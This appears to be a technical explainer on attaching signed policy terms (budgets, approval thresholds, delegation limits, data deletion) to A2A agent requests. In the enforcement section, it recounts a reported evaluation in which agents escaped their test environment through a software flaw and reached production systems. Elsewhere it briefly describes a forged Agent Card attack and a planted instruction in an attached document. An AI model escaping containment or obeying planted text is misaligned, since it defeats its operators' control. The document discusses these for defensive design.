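# Policy envelopes for agent-to-agent requests: carrying and enforcing governance metadata in A2A-style protocols

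## How A2A requests work and what a policy envelope adds

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one AI agent find another, send it messages and track the resulting task. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out steps towards a goal. The client agent sends a request, and the remote agent receives it and does the work. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and the two principals are often different companies.

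An A2A request describes a piece of work but has no standard place for the terms on which the principal wants it done, such as who authorised it, what it may cost and how long the remote agent may keep the data. A policy envelope is a structured, usually signed set of such terms sent with the request. A2A does not define a policy envelope but allows one to be added.

### Origin and stewardship

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the A2A project on 23 June. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. That August, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, previously an alternative to A2A, merged into it.

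Version 1.0.0 followed in March 2026. In his developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) says the text was frozen on 12 March and warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong about individual fields. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes the release as the first stable version ready for production. Version 1.0.1 came out in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*. Under A2A's versioning rules, the third digit does not affect whether two agents can communicate, so both releases count as 1.0.

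A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, the day the foundation published *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) and Axios published *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so A2A remained under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's other projects include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools and data sources, and agentgateway, which manages routing and policy for agent traffic. A remote agent often uses both protocols in a single job, receiving its task over A2A and then using MCP to reach the databases and services it needs.

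More than 150 organisations back the protocol, as the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* reported in April 2026, but backing it does not necessarily mean using it daily. The main evidence of production use is the Agentic AI Foundation's own list, which includes Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, handing long-running tasks to agents inside other apps. Tencent is also connecting WeChat to such assistants, with what the foundation describes as "dual authorization", though it doesn't explain what that involves.

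### A delivery with conditions attached

Suppose that retailer A has sold goods to a customer abroad. A's agent asks the agent of freight company B to book the delivery, and B's agent in turn asks the agent of customs broker C for clearance. A attaches six terms:

- the purpose is "delivery booking";
- spending may reach at most €2,000 in total;
- a human must approve any single commitment above €500;
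- recipients must delete the customer's address within 24 hours;
- B may delegate the work at most one step further;
- the authority is valid for 15 minutes.

A €600 booking is well within the total but still needs a person's approval. B's request to C uses up the single delegation, so C may not pass the clearance to a fourth firm. The duty to delete the address continues into the next day, even though B's authority to act for A expires after 15 minutes.

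### From Agent Card to artifact

A's agent begins with B's Agent Card, a JSON document describing B's agent. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the card a fixed path on B's web domain, though A can also find the card in a registry or store its address in A's own configuration. The card lists the agent's skills, such as "book a delivery", each with an identifier and a plain-language description. It also lists the endpoints that accept requests, in B's order of preference, and A's agent uses the first one whose transport it supports. B may sign the card so that A can check where it came from.

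Authentication comes next. B's card lists the kinds of credential B accepts, such as an API key or a token under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program limited access to a service. A obtains the credential outside A2A, and A's agent sends it in the headers of every request.

Now A's agent can send a message, the protocol's unit of communication. A message has an identifier, a role that shows whether the client or the server sent it, and one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one kind of content: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. For the delivery, one part might hold the sentence "Book a delivery for this order" and another the weight, dimensions and customer's address as JSON. The message also has an optional metadata map, a free-form set of keys and values, where an extension (an addition to A2A identified by its own URI) can place its data.

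B's agent may answer with either a stateless message, which ends the interaction at once, or a stateful task, as the A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains. A message is enough for a question about opening hours, but a delivery booking calls for a task, the protocol's unit of work. B's server gives the task a unique identifier, and a context ID can group the booking with related tasks, such as an earlier request for a quote.

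The task's state is first "submitted" and then "working". The task can pause because B needs more input or an authorisation that it lacks. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. B may reject it at the outset, or later once its agent has determined that it cannot or will not proceed. Once the task has ended, it accepts no further messages.

By default, the call that sends the message returns only when the task has ended or paused. This is better suited to quick answers than to long tasks, such as a booking that waits on customs, so A's agent can request an immediate return. It can then poll B's server for the task's current state, receive updates as a stream over an open connection, or register a web address where B sends notifications.

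Meanwhile, B's agent contacts C's agent. In that exchange, B's agent is the client and C's is the remote agent, and the sequence starts again with C's card, B's credentials and a new task on C's server. A sees little of this because A2A treats every remote agent as opaque. In Ghumare's account, this means the client gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The protocol doesn't require B to tell A about C.

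When the work is done, B's agent returns the task's outputs, called artifacts, which here might be a booking confirmation and a customs reference. The specification recommends artifacts for results and messages for conversation. Policy written into a message may not be preserved, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the client cannot rely on finding them there without a separate agreement. An instruction such as "delete the address by tomorrow" could affect B's work without appearing in the record that A later retrieves.

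### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

A2A requires both sides to encrypt their traffic in production, and the client should verify the server's certificate. The remote agent's server must authenticate every request and check authorisation for every operation, including reading, listing or cancelling a task. It must not reveal tasks that the caller has no right to see. If another retailer guessed the ID of A's delivery task, B's server would have to respond as though the task did not exist.

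These rules establish who is calling and require B to check whether the caller may proceed, but B decides what to check. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes authorisation logic as "implementation-specific" and lists possible factors: the skill in question, the actions within a task, data access policies and OAuth scopes (the labelled permissions attached to a token). Leaving this open makes sense because a freight company might grant access by customer account and a hospital by clinical role, and one permission model would fit neither well.

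This is a problem for the client, because A2A has no standard place to put the client's terms. A's six terms compare with A2A's data model as follows.

| A's term | What A2A supplies | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: delivery booking | Free text in a message part; skill descriptions on B's card | No field for a purpose, or for the skill that A is invoking |
| At most €2,000 in total | Nothing specific | A spending limit and a running total |
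| Human approval above €500 | A task state in which B can pause for authorisation | The threshold, and what an approval covers |
| Address deleted within 24 hours | A general duty to obey data protection law, and advice to adopt a retention policy | A deletion deadline for the data in one request |
| One further delegation | B's freedom to act as a client towards C | Any count of steps, or limit on them |
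| Valid for 15 minutes | Timestamps on the task's status | An expiry time for the authority behind the request |

Existing credentials close part of this gap. A token can carry an expiry time and a list of scopes, and B can refuse an expired token. But the token typically describes what A's agent may do at B's service in general, so it would be the same for a €200 parcel and a €1,900 consignment. It also may not identify the person at A who wanted the delivery. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, documentation from before version 1.0, says that A2A payloads carry no user or client identity because the transport layer handles identity. Version 1.0 keeps that division.

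AGNTCY, an agent-identity project that Cisco started and contributed to the Linux Foundation, has made the most detailed list of what A2A lacks. It separates standing authority (what an agent may do in general) from task-bound authority (what it may do for one piece of work). A2A has no standard way to bind a credential to a particular task, and no field in which a caller names the operation it wants, so the remote agent has to infer the operation from the content of the message's parts. AGNTCY offers identity and access-control software for agents, so it has an interest in the gap being real, but its claims are easy to check, and the specification's definitions of a message and a task support them. AGNTCY also regards the omission as a deliberate boundary in A2A's design, which seems right because the specification openly leaves the matter to implementers.

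### Side-channels and envelopes

A could write its six terms into the text of the message. This would require no new mechanism, and B's language model would probably understand the terms, but B's other software would not. A payment system, for example, cannot reliably extract a €2,000 ceiling from prose. A later sentence in the message or in an attached document might also contradict the ceiling, and the model would then have to judge which sentence is an instruction from A and which is only material for the job.

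A governance side-channel avoids this. It is a place in or beside a request, such as a reserved key in the message's metadata map, that carries policy information separately from the task content. The term is unrelated to side channels in computer security, which leak information unintentionally through things like timing or power use. The policy envelope is the data carried in the governance side-channel. It contains A's six terms as named fields with defined values, usually with a signature so that B can tell who set them and whether anyone has changed them since.

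The field has no settled name for either thing. The A2A specification refers only to extensions and metadata. AGNTCY uses the term "task authorization profile" for a verifiable object that ties together an agent's identity, a task ID, the permitted actions and resources, limits on delegation, proof that the credential's holder is its rightful user, and a short lifetime. This covers much of what a policy envelope would contain, but its emphasis is on permission to act. A's rule about the customer's address is different because it governs what B does with data after the permitted action is over. AGNTCY labels its sample profile as illustrative and does not issue such profiles today.

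In a policy envelope, "governance" means the limits that one principal sets on a single request for the agents that act for it, such as A's €2,000 ceiling. Writers on multi-agent systems also use the word for collective decision-making, where several agents vote, negotiate or settle on common rules. In announcements about A2A itself, "neutral governance" refers to who controls the protocol's development.

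### Deciding and enforcing

An envelope can stop an action only if some component reads its terms, compares them with what the agent is about to do, and has the power to block it. Access-control systems divide this work between a decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns an answer, and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request accordingly.

In the delivery example, B might run a gateway, an intermediary that inspects, changes or blocks requests between agents. When B's agent is about to confirm a booking at €600, the gateway holds the confirmation and sends the price and A's terms to a policy service. The service finds that €600 exceeds the €500 threshold and returns the decision that a human must approve. The service is the decision point, and the gateway, which holds the confirmation until the approval arrives, is the enforcement point. One program can fill both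 roles, but the distinction is still useful because decision and enforcement can fail separately. The gateway may fail to enforce a correct decision, or B's agent may reach the booking system by a route that bypasses the gateway.

The second failure has a recent parallel in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, which AGNTCY uses to open its case for task-bound authority. Agents with a legitimate objective exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their isolated test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AGNTCY argues that this path was open because authority was attached to the agent and not to the task. Narrower authority might have limited what the agents could reach with valid credentials. But a better statement of their limits would not have stopped them from escaping through a software flaw, because that route bypasses the enforcement point.

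B already has some form of both roles, since A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation. Today that check evaluates B's own policy about its callers. An envelope would add A's terms, so B's systems would have to check both whether A is a customer in good standing and whether A agreed to pay for this booking. Both components would still run on B's machines and under B's control, even when applying A's terms means B loses the sale.

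## Where policy data can travel in an A2A request

B's systems can apply A's terms only if A puts them where B's software reads them. An A2A exchange could carry policy data in six places. HTTPS hides the request from outsiders on the network, but B can read everything A sends, and so can any gateway that decrypts the traffic on the way.

| Carrier | Who can read it | Does it survive in the task history? | What an unaware agent does |
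|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header or other service parameter | B's server and gateways, without opening the body | No | Ignores it |
| Metadata on the request | B's server and gateways that parse the body | Only if B copies it there | Ignores it |
| Metadata on the message | B's server and gateways that parse the body; later, anyone B allows to see the task | Yes, if B keeps the message | Ignores it, but may store it |
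| Dedicated message part | As for message metadata, and often B's language model | Yes, if B keeps the message | Rejects the media type, drops the part or treats it as content |
| Access token | B's server and gateways; for some tokens, only the issuer can look up the contents | No | Checks the token and ignores unfamiliar claims |
| Static parameters on B's Agent Card | Anyone who can fetch the card | No | Publishes none, since B writes the card |

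A header suits short facts that a gateway needs quickly, such as when A's authority expires. In A2A, such a value is a service parameter, which HTTP carries as a header and gRPC, a binary alternative to JSON, carries as call metadata. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two service parameters, A2A-Version and A2A-Extensions, and reserves no header for policy. Headers can accompany every operation, including task retrieval, whose request has no metadata field. But they hold only text, and many web servers limit them to a few kilobytes, which a signed envelope could exceed after several delegations.

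A metadata map can hold the whole envelope. A2A has one map on the request and another on the message inside it, and the project's documents differ on which one an extension should use. The guide *Extensions in A2A* puts its sample data in the request's map. The specification's example uses the message's map and also lists the extension's URI in the message's `extensions` field. The message is the better place for policy because a task's history consists of messages. If B keeps A's message, the terms stay with the instructions they govern. Each part of a message also has a metadata map, so A could attach the deletion rule to only the part that holds the customer's address.

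Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for Google's hosted version of the protocol, has the same maps on messages, parts and artifacts. The maps are of type `Struct`, which stores every number as floating point, so a spending limit is safer stored as text.

Software that doesn't support the extension will usually ignore the metadata without raising an error. The sample server in Ghumare's guide, which he shortened from the A2A project's own example, passes only the message text to the agent. If B ran this server, A's €2,000 ceiling would reach the server but not the agent.

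B is more likely to refuse a request if the envelope is in a dedicated part. A can send the envelope as structured data with its own media type, the label that identifies a format. B's card lists the media types that its agent accepts, and A2A has an error, ContentTypeNotSupportedError, for a part in any other format. Not every server will check, though. If A labels the envelope as ordinary JSON, B's agent may pass it to the language model with the rest of the job, as if A had written the envelope's terms into the text.

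An access token goes straight to the component that decides whether to admit the call. If B accepts signed JSON Web Tokens, the token can hold A's other terms as extra claims alongside the expiry time. But under the standard for these tokens, recipients should ignore claims they don't understand, so unfamiliar claims are no more effective than unfamiliar metadata. B or its identity provider may also issue the token, which gives A little control over its contents. In Google Cloud's version, the same two OAuth scopes cover sending a message, listing tasks and cancelling a task.

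A should not solve this by putting a token in the metadata. Ghumare warns that every agent in a chain can read credentials sent in A2A messages, so C could obtain a credential that A meant for B.

Static parameters carry information from B to A in the `params` object of an extension's entry on B's Agent Card. The A2A extension for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, requires each agent to state on its Agent Card what role it plays in a payment, and a JSON schema fixes the format of the extension's parameters. B could similarly declare that it deletes delivery addresses within 24 hours. Such a declaration applies to every client, and clients may cache the card, so it cannot hold the terms of one booking.

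For the delivery, the message's metadata is the best home for A's terms, with the A2A-Extensions header to announce them.

### Activating an extension

An extension stays inactive unless the client asks for it, and each request has to ask again. Activation has four steps:

1. B declares the extension on its Agent Card. The entry gives the extension's URI, a description, any parameters and a flag that shows whether clients must use it.
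2. A's agent lists the URI in the A2A-Extensions header of its request. Commas separate the URIs if there are several.
3. B's server compares the list with the extensions it supports. It activates those it recognises and may ignore the others.
4. B's response should repeat the header with the URIs that B activated.

A's request for the delivery could look like this:

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
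Host: b.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
A2A-Version: 1.0
A2A-Extensions: urn:example:policy-envelope:v1

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Book a delivery for this order."},
      {"data": {"weightKg": 18, "deliverTo": "(customer address)"},
       "mediaType": "application/json"}
    ],
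    "extensions": ["urn:example:policy-envelope:v1"],
    "metadata": {
      "urn:example:policy-envelope:v1": {
        "purpose": "delivery booking",
        "maxTotal": "2000 EUR",
        "humanApprovalAbove": "500 EUR",
        "deleteAddressWithin": "24h",
        "furtherDelegations": 1,
        "expires": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z"
      }
    }
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
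}
```

The extension and its field names are invented, and a real envelope would usually have a signature. The URI appears in the header to request that B activate the extension, in the `extensions` list to show that this message contains extension data, and in the metadata as the key under which B's software finds the terms.

If B supports the extension, its response should include the same A2A-Extensions line. If B doesn't, the request is still valid, and B's agent can book the delivery as though the last six fields were absent.

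Version mismatches and missing dependencies have the same result. An extension's URI should include its version, and an agent that supports only version 1 should ignore a request for version 2. The specification forbids falling back automatically to the older version, so A would lose all six terms, not just the newest one. To avoid this, A could list both URIs and include the terms in both formats. Extensions can also depend on one another, and the client has to activate each dependency itself. If the policy extension relies on a separate signing extension, A's header must name both.

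Even the header's name can cause a mismatch. It used to be X-A2A-Extensions, and some documentation still uses that name, including the pages for A2UI (an extension for agent-generated user interfaces) and ADK (Google's Agent Development Kit). A server that reads only one name would miss extension requests sent under the other. A can avoid this by sending both headers.

A2UI also works without activation, since an agent can act on the data it finds in the metadata. This does little harm when the data describes a screen layout. A policy extension should require the header, because without it A has no echo to check for.

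Each request activates its own extensions, even within a long task. If B asks for a missing postcode and A's agent replies without the header, the extension is inactive for that reply, but A presumably still wants its €2,000 ceiling to apply to the booking. A2A doesn't define whether terms last for the whole task, so the extension's own specification has to.

### Only the remote agent can insist

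B can mark an extension as required on its card. If A's agent then sends a request without declaring support, B's server must return ExtensionSupportRequiredError, an HTTP 400 response with a specific reason. The guide says only that the agent should reject such a request. It also advises agents to require extensions sparingly, because a required extension shuts out every client that lacks it, and gives message signing as a suitable case.

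B might well want to require policy envelopes. For example, a freight company that books expensive shipments for software agents has good reason to demand proof of what each agent is allowed to spend. But the flag helps A only if B sets it.

A has no matching flag to mark an extension as essential, because the A2A-Extensions header is a plain list of URIs. A2A Project's *Extensions*, an earlier edition of the guide, already had agents declare extensions and clients opt in. B must return an error if A's request names a version of A2A that B doesn't support, but if the request names an unsupported extension, B should carry on without it.

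In *A2A Extensions*, Google's announcement of the mechanism, Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) described a larger role for clients, writing that extensions let them "add additional requirements that remote agents should support". Their example is a system from the company Identity Machines, with gates that can check a task's purpose, budget and use of personal data before an agent accepts it. This covers much of what A wants, but only where someone has installed such a gate in front of the remote agent, because B's server can ignore a requirement that A expresses in an extension.

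SOAP, an older XML messaging standard that many companies used for web services in the 2000s, gave the sender this power. It divides a message's header into blocks, and the sender can set an attribute called `mustUnderstand` on any of them. Before processing the message, the receiving software must check the mandatory blocks addressed to it, and if it does not understand one, it must stop and return a fault. With SOAP, A could have marked its terms as mandatory, and a freight system without policy support would have refused the booking. A could also have addressed the block to the next machine on the route, so that a gateway had to understand it as well.

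`mustUnderstand` prevents a compliant receiver from acting on a request whose policy terms it does not recognise. It does not ensure that a receiver follows the terms it does recognise. B's software could recognise the ceiling and still book a €2,400 shipment, through a bug or by design. Unrecognised terms are probably the more common cause of failure while few agents support any policy extension.

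Because A2A lets agents ignore extensions they don't know, agents with different extensions can still work together, and a new extension doesn't break old software. But no extension can supply a true equivalent of `mustUnderstand`, since an agent that doesn't know the extension would ignore that rule too. That would require a change to A2A itself.

### What a careful client can do beforehand

A's simplest precaution is to read B's card and use another agent if the extension's exact URI is missing. Some agents offer a fuller card to clients that have logged in, and A should check that one if it exists, because its contents may differ. The card needs a valid signature from B. Ghumare describes an attack in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send requests. Even a genuine card proves only that B claims to support the extension.

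A can also withhold the customer's address at first. Its agent asks for a quote and sends only the weight, the destination country and the policy envelope. If the response echoes the extension's URI, A sends the address in another message, with the header and the envelope attached again. If the response doesn't echo the URI, B may have ignored the terms, or it may have applied them and left out the echo, which the guide recommends but doesn't require. A can't tell which happened, so it should treat a missing echo as a refusal. Even an echo is weak evidence that B applied the terms, since a server could return the URI of every extension it supports without applying them.

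By default, B's server responds only when the task has ended or paused, so A might not find out whether the echo is missing until the €1,900 booking is confirmed. The example therefore sets `returnImmediately` to true. A streamed response would also deliver the headers early. If the echo is missing, A could then try to cancel the task, but A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds, and cancelling a booking doesn't delete an address that B already has.

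Finally, A can make a request that unaware agents already reject, using either the separate media type or a method extension, which adds a new operation to the protocol. If A's agent calls an operation for bookings under policy, a server that lacks the extension returns an error that the method does not exist, and no booking begins. This comes closest to SOAP's behaviour, but it reduces compatibility, because B would need to adopt a special operation that general A2A tools wouldn't recognise. B still receives the request it refuses, so A should leave the address out until B has accepted the terms.

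### Policy data on the way back

Some policy data has to travel from B to A. A may need confirmation that B accepted the deletion deadline, and B may need to restrict how A uses the customs reference.

An artifact is the natural carrier for both. It is part of the task's results and, like a message, has a metadata map and a list of the extensions it uses. Streamed updates also have metadata maps, but a client that loses its connection may miss some of them. The specification states that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information."

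This warning concerns what either side can recover later. A would notice if its original request were lost, because it gets a response or an error. If B pauses the task to ask for approval of a €600 booking, A can reconnect and find the task still paused, with B's question attached to its status. But if B mentions in a progress message that it has shared the address with C, that message may never enter the task's history. B should therefore record the disclosure in an artifact, and A should keep its own copy of the envelope. A's agent also has to ask for artifacts when it lists its tasks, since B's server leaves them out by default.

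Push notifications, which B sends to A's registered web address, carry the same objects as a stream. B must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures or deliver the same one twice. If A keeps a running total from these notifications, a duplicate could make it count the same €600 booking twice and use up €1,200 of the €2,000 budget. The specified format has no header for active extensions, so A has to recognise policy data from the object itself.

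In a traceability extension that Stephens and colleagues describe, for example, the remote agent sends back a structured log of the tools and agents it called. If one of those agents also supports the extension, the remote agent's log includes that agent's log. In the delivery example, A would learn that B had contacted C. But B writes the log, so A cannot independently check whether it is complete.

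Companies that use A2A have found they need such data. An engineering team at the cloud data company Eon reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry enough provenance for a second person to check an agent's answer. The team also had trouble with A2A's lack of user identity, but says it would choose the protocol again.

### Bindings other than HTTP

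A2A can run over other transports through custom bindings, which map its operations and data onto a different messaging system. A client may not know which transport it will use until it reads the card. Under EMQX's specification for A2A over MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, a client can fetch B's card over HTTP and then choose to send its request over MQTT.

The choice between message metadata and headers matters more for custom bindings. Every binding must preserve A2A's data model, so a policy envelope in the message's metadata stays where it is, but a header may have no direct equivalent. Each custom binding must document how it transmits service parameters. If the transport has no headers, the binding might put these parameters in a metadata field in the body, where a gateway that checks only headers would miss them.

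Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* shows a working alternative. In Solace's Agent Mesh, agents communicate through an event broker, a server that receives messages on named topics and passes them to subscribers. Each message carries text values called user properties, which software can read without opening the message. One of them, `a2aExtensions`, does the job of the A2A-Extensions header. A bridge between the two systems must translate the name exactly, because Solace's properties are case-sensitive and HTTP headers are not. Solace calls reading the properties with the wrong case the most common A2A bug. The bridge must also translate the messages themselves, because Solace's still use method names and type labels that A2A dropped in version 1.0.

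Some of the properties resemble A's terms. `callDepth` counts how many times agents have passed a task on, and each agent limits the depth it accepts. This is close to A's rule of one further delegation, but the limit belongs to the receiving agent, not the client. Another property records whether the system where the request began can ask a person for input. If it can't, a tool that needs approval gets a denial so that the task doesn't wait forever, and A's €500 threshold needs the same safeguard.

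The mesh also carries permissions in two places. A signed token, issued for each task, contains the user's identity and permitted scopes, and an older, unsigned field can also list capabilities. A compromised agent could forward a genuine token with an inflated list, so Solace tells receivers to take permissions only from the token. For now, receivers accept an unsigned list that narrows those permissions, and they drop and log anything that widens them. In a planned stricter mode, they will reject any mismatch.

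Receivers can check the token with the verification keys that components publish through the broker. The broker's access rules stop one component from posing as another. To use this scheme between their companies, A and B would first have to agree on who runs the broker.

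## What a policy envelope has to say

The six fields in the sample request are too vague for B's software to apply. "24h" has no start time, "2000 EUR" may or may not include customs duty, and nothing identifies who at A wants the delivery. A usable envelope has to contain the answers to the questions B faces when the request arrives.

### Ten questions for the receiver

| What B needs to know | A's answer for the delivery | What can go wrong without it |
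|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Retailer A, at the request of its order desk | B knows which agent called but not who owes the money |
| For which task? | The delivery of this order | Someone reuses the terms to book a different delivery |
| Which operation? | Book the delivery and request clearance | B has to infer from prose what it may do |
| For what purpose? | Delivery booking | B adds the customer's address to a marketing list |
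| On which data, and with what limits? | The customer's address, deleted within 24 hours | The address stays in B's systems indefinitely |
| Up to what cost? | €2,000 in total | B makes several commitments, each modest, that add up to more than A can pay |
| Until when? | 15 minutes after A issues the envelope | A delayed request books a shipment that A has since placed elsewhere |
| May B delegate? | One step further | C passes the clearance to a firm that A has never heard of |
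| When must a person approve? | For any single commitment above €500 | A €600 booking goes through because it is below the total |
| Which record must B keep? | The terms, any approvals and the confirmation | Neither company can prove in a dispute which terms applied |

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), an individual draft, has a similar list for access tokens, with claims for agent identity, task context, operational constraints, delegation chains and human oversight. The list has no heading for what a recipient does with the data afterwards.

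Software needs more than a field's name to apply a term. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires anyone who adds a constraint to the payments protocol to supply a unique type, a schema and an evaluation algorithm. The algorithm is usually the hard part. To apply A's €2,000 limit, for example, B has to keep a running total of what it has already committed and add each new price to it. The payment API provider Dakota points out that if each payee has its own budget and there is no overall ceiling, every new payee raises the amount an agent can spend. B could then commit €500 each to a haulier, a warehouse, an insurer, a packer and a broker, and spend €2,500 without needing approval.

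A policy envelope needs a threshold for human approval, which a yes-or-no flag can't express. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential with a limit per transaction, a daily cap and an approval flag. The specified algorithm refuses any action above the limits and then, if the flag is on, sends every remaining action to a person, although the reference implementation doesn't include the approval step yet. Neither setting matches A's rule. With a €500 limit, the software would refuse the €600 booking outright, and with the flag on, a person would have to approve even a €50 one.

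An approval also needs a scope. AGNTCY notes that under A2A's working draft, agents must not assume that an approval obtained during a pause covers later messages on the same task. The implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension can change this default. The envelope should therefore state whether approval of a €600 booking also covers a €600 replacement if the first carrier cancels.

Purpose is the hardest field to evaluate. B's software can look up "delivery booking" in a list of accepted purposes, but a match doesn't show that B's later uses of the address fit that purpose. AGNTCY makes a similar point about a task's objective, which helps a person judge a request but isn't something a server can check a call against. The field still has some value because it records why A disclosed the address.

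### Naming the operation

B's access rules identify skills by name. For example, one rule might let retailers use "book-delivery" and another might deny them "amend-declaration". When B's agent calls a tool over MCP, the request contains the tool's name, and AGNTCY's access-control software matches its rules against that name, as in a documented rule for the tool `gmail_find_email`. But an A2A message doesn't name a skill, so when A's request reaches B, a policy engine has no skill name to match against the rules, even if B's Agent Card lists the permissions each skill requires.

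Name-based rules therefore first apply when B's agent calls a tool. By then the agent may already have sent the customer's address to C, since that request doesn't name a skill either.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation. For the delivery, A would add this to the message's metadata:

```
"https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
  "skillId": "book-delivery",
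  "actions": ["book", "request-clearance"],
  "resources": ["order:20417"]
}
```

A takes the skill identifier from B's card. The actions are the steps A expects B to take, and the resources are the things the work should affect.

B can use the declaration twice. Before the language model reads the message, B's gateway looks up "book-delivery" in its rules for A and refuses the request if A has no access to that skill. Later, B's software compares the work with the declaration. Suppose the attached packing list contains a planted sentence asking B to redirect another customer's parcel. That parcel doesn't belong to order 20417, so B can refuse the task or pause it for authorisation. The declaration can only narrow what A may already do, because otherwise A could gain access just by declaring it.

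The later comparison depends on how well B maps the declared actions to its own tools. B publishes its skill identifiers, but A2A provides no list of actions or resources, so "book" might mean `create_shipment` at B and something else at another carrier. The extension is also only a proposal. AGNTCY labels its sample illustrative, and the extension is unregistered and has only a placeholder URI.

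A declared operation doesn't replace a purpose, since B might look up the same address to deliver a parcel or to send advertising. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) blurs the two. It proposes a signed message called a Governed Object, whose purpose field states the use for which the sender discloses the data. But it also requests a public registry of purpose values, and the first five entries are payment operations, such as `action:hold` and `action:capture`. A payment company that receives `action:capture` learns that the sender wants to collect money, but not whether it may use the payment data for credit scoring.

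### Spending terms in AP2

AP2 has the most developed spending terms of any format here. The vendor Eco dates the current version, 0.2.0, to April 2026. AP2 has since become a project of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and the alliance's working groups are continuing to develop it.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate, which are signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the payment network, and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. Each mandate has an open form, which sets conditions for purchases the agent may make on its own, and a closed form, which specifies one purchase.

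For an unattended purchase, the user approves the open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. The agent finds a suitable offer, fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The recipients then check that the closed mandates meet the conditions in the open ones. They must do this in deterministic code, because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. In the documentation's sample, the open Payment Mandate lasts an hour and allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant. The closed mandate authorizes a payment of $199 for a pair of shoes.

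A could express its spending terms with the constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, treating B as the merchant. An amount range would cap each payment at €500, a budget would cap the total at €2,000, and a recurrence constraint would let A's agent use the mandate repeatedly. A €600 booking would fail the amount range. B or the credential provider could then return an `unresolved_constraint` error, so that a person at A approves the closed mandate directly. AP2 has no field for an approval threshold, but the amount range and this error together would give A one.

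The total is less secure, because AP2's budget counts payments under the open mandate, and a €600 payment that a person approves directly appears to fall outside that count. A's agent could still spend the full €2,000, for a total of €2,600, unless A replaced the open mandate with one for €1,400. Someone also has to keep the count, and Farigate, whose gate verifies AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them.

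Recipients can also misread the units. AP2 defines the amount range in whole minor units, so 20000 means $200, but the example below that definition has a maximum of 100.50. AP2 defines the budget only as a "number", with 1000.00 as its example. If A wants a ceiling of €2,000, writing 2000 sets it at €20 if the recipient reads cents, and writing 200000 sets it at €200,000 if the recipient reads euros. Chapman advises senders to use text or whole numbers in a stated minor unit.

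AP2 has no field for a deletion deadline or for the purpose of sharing data, and it leaves delegation from one agent to another out of scope. A could pay B under AP2 and send its other terms in a separate envelope. Adoption was still at the early pilot stage in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*. The August version of UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, includes AP2's mandates as an extension, active only when both the business and the platform support it.

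### How the formats compare

AGNTCY's task authorization object comes closest to AP2's level of detail, but it covers actions instead of purchases. The sample names the person behind the request, the agents acting for them and the A2A task. It allows one action, "restart", on one service, and expires half an hour after the example task pauses for approval. It has no fields for cost or data retention. It records who acts for whom but doesn't limit further delegation, which AGNTCY says a finished profile should do.

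Stephens and colleagues cite the policy gates at Identity Machines for their checks on purpose and budget. These sound closer to what A needs, but the company's *Iron Book Extension (ironbook-a2a-extension)* defines only three metadata fields: the agent's identifier, an authentication token and a "context". The receiving server passes the decision to the company's own software. Because the extension defines no format for a budget, another vendor could not read one without that software. The extension also puts a token in the message, which Ghumare warns against.

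Asqav, which sells governance tools for agents, puts its fields on the Agent Card. In *Governance metadata in A2A Agent Cards, shipping the superset*, Gomes Marques presents a trust score, a retention period and a set of rights to reuse data. The trust score halves the weight of a success every 45 days. The agent signs these fields itself, but Gomes Marques says independent verifiers can recompute the score from signed records. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* is stricter, treating self-reported claims as informational only and preferring endorsements from a registry.

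Asqav's most useful idea for an envelope is a link to a licence. Gomes Marques notes that one company may read a ban on derivative works as a ban on training models, while another reads it as a ban on including the output in a product. A link to the full legal text settles which meaning applies. A deletion rule can also be read in more than one way. The parcel's label has to show the address until the driver arrives, so A's 24-hour deadline can only cover copies in the recipients' computer systems.

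| Format | Applies to | Terms it includes | A's terms it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
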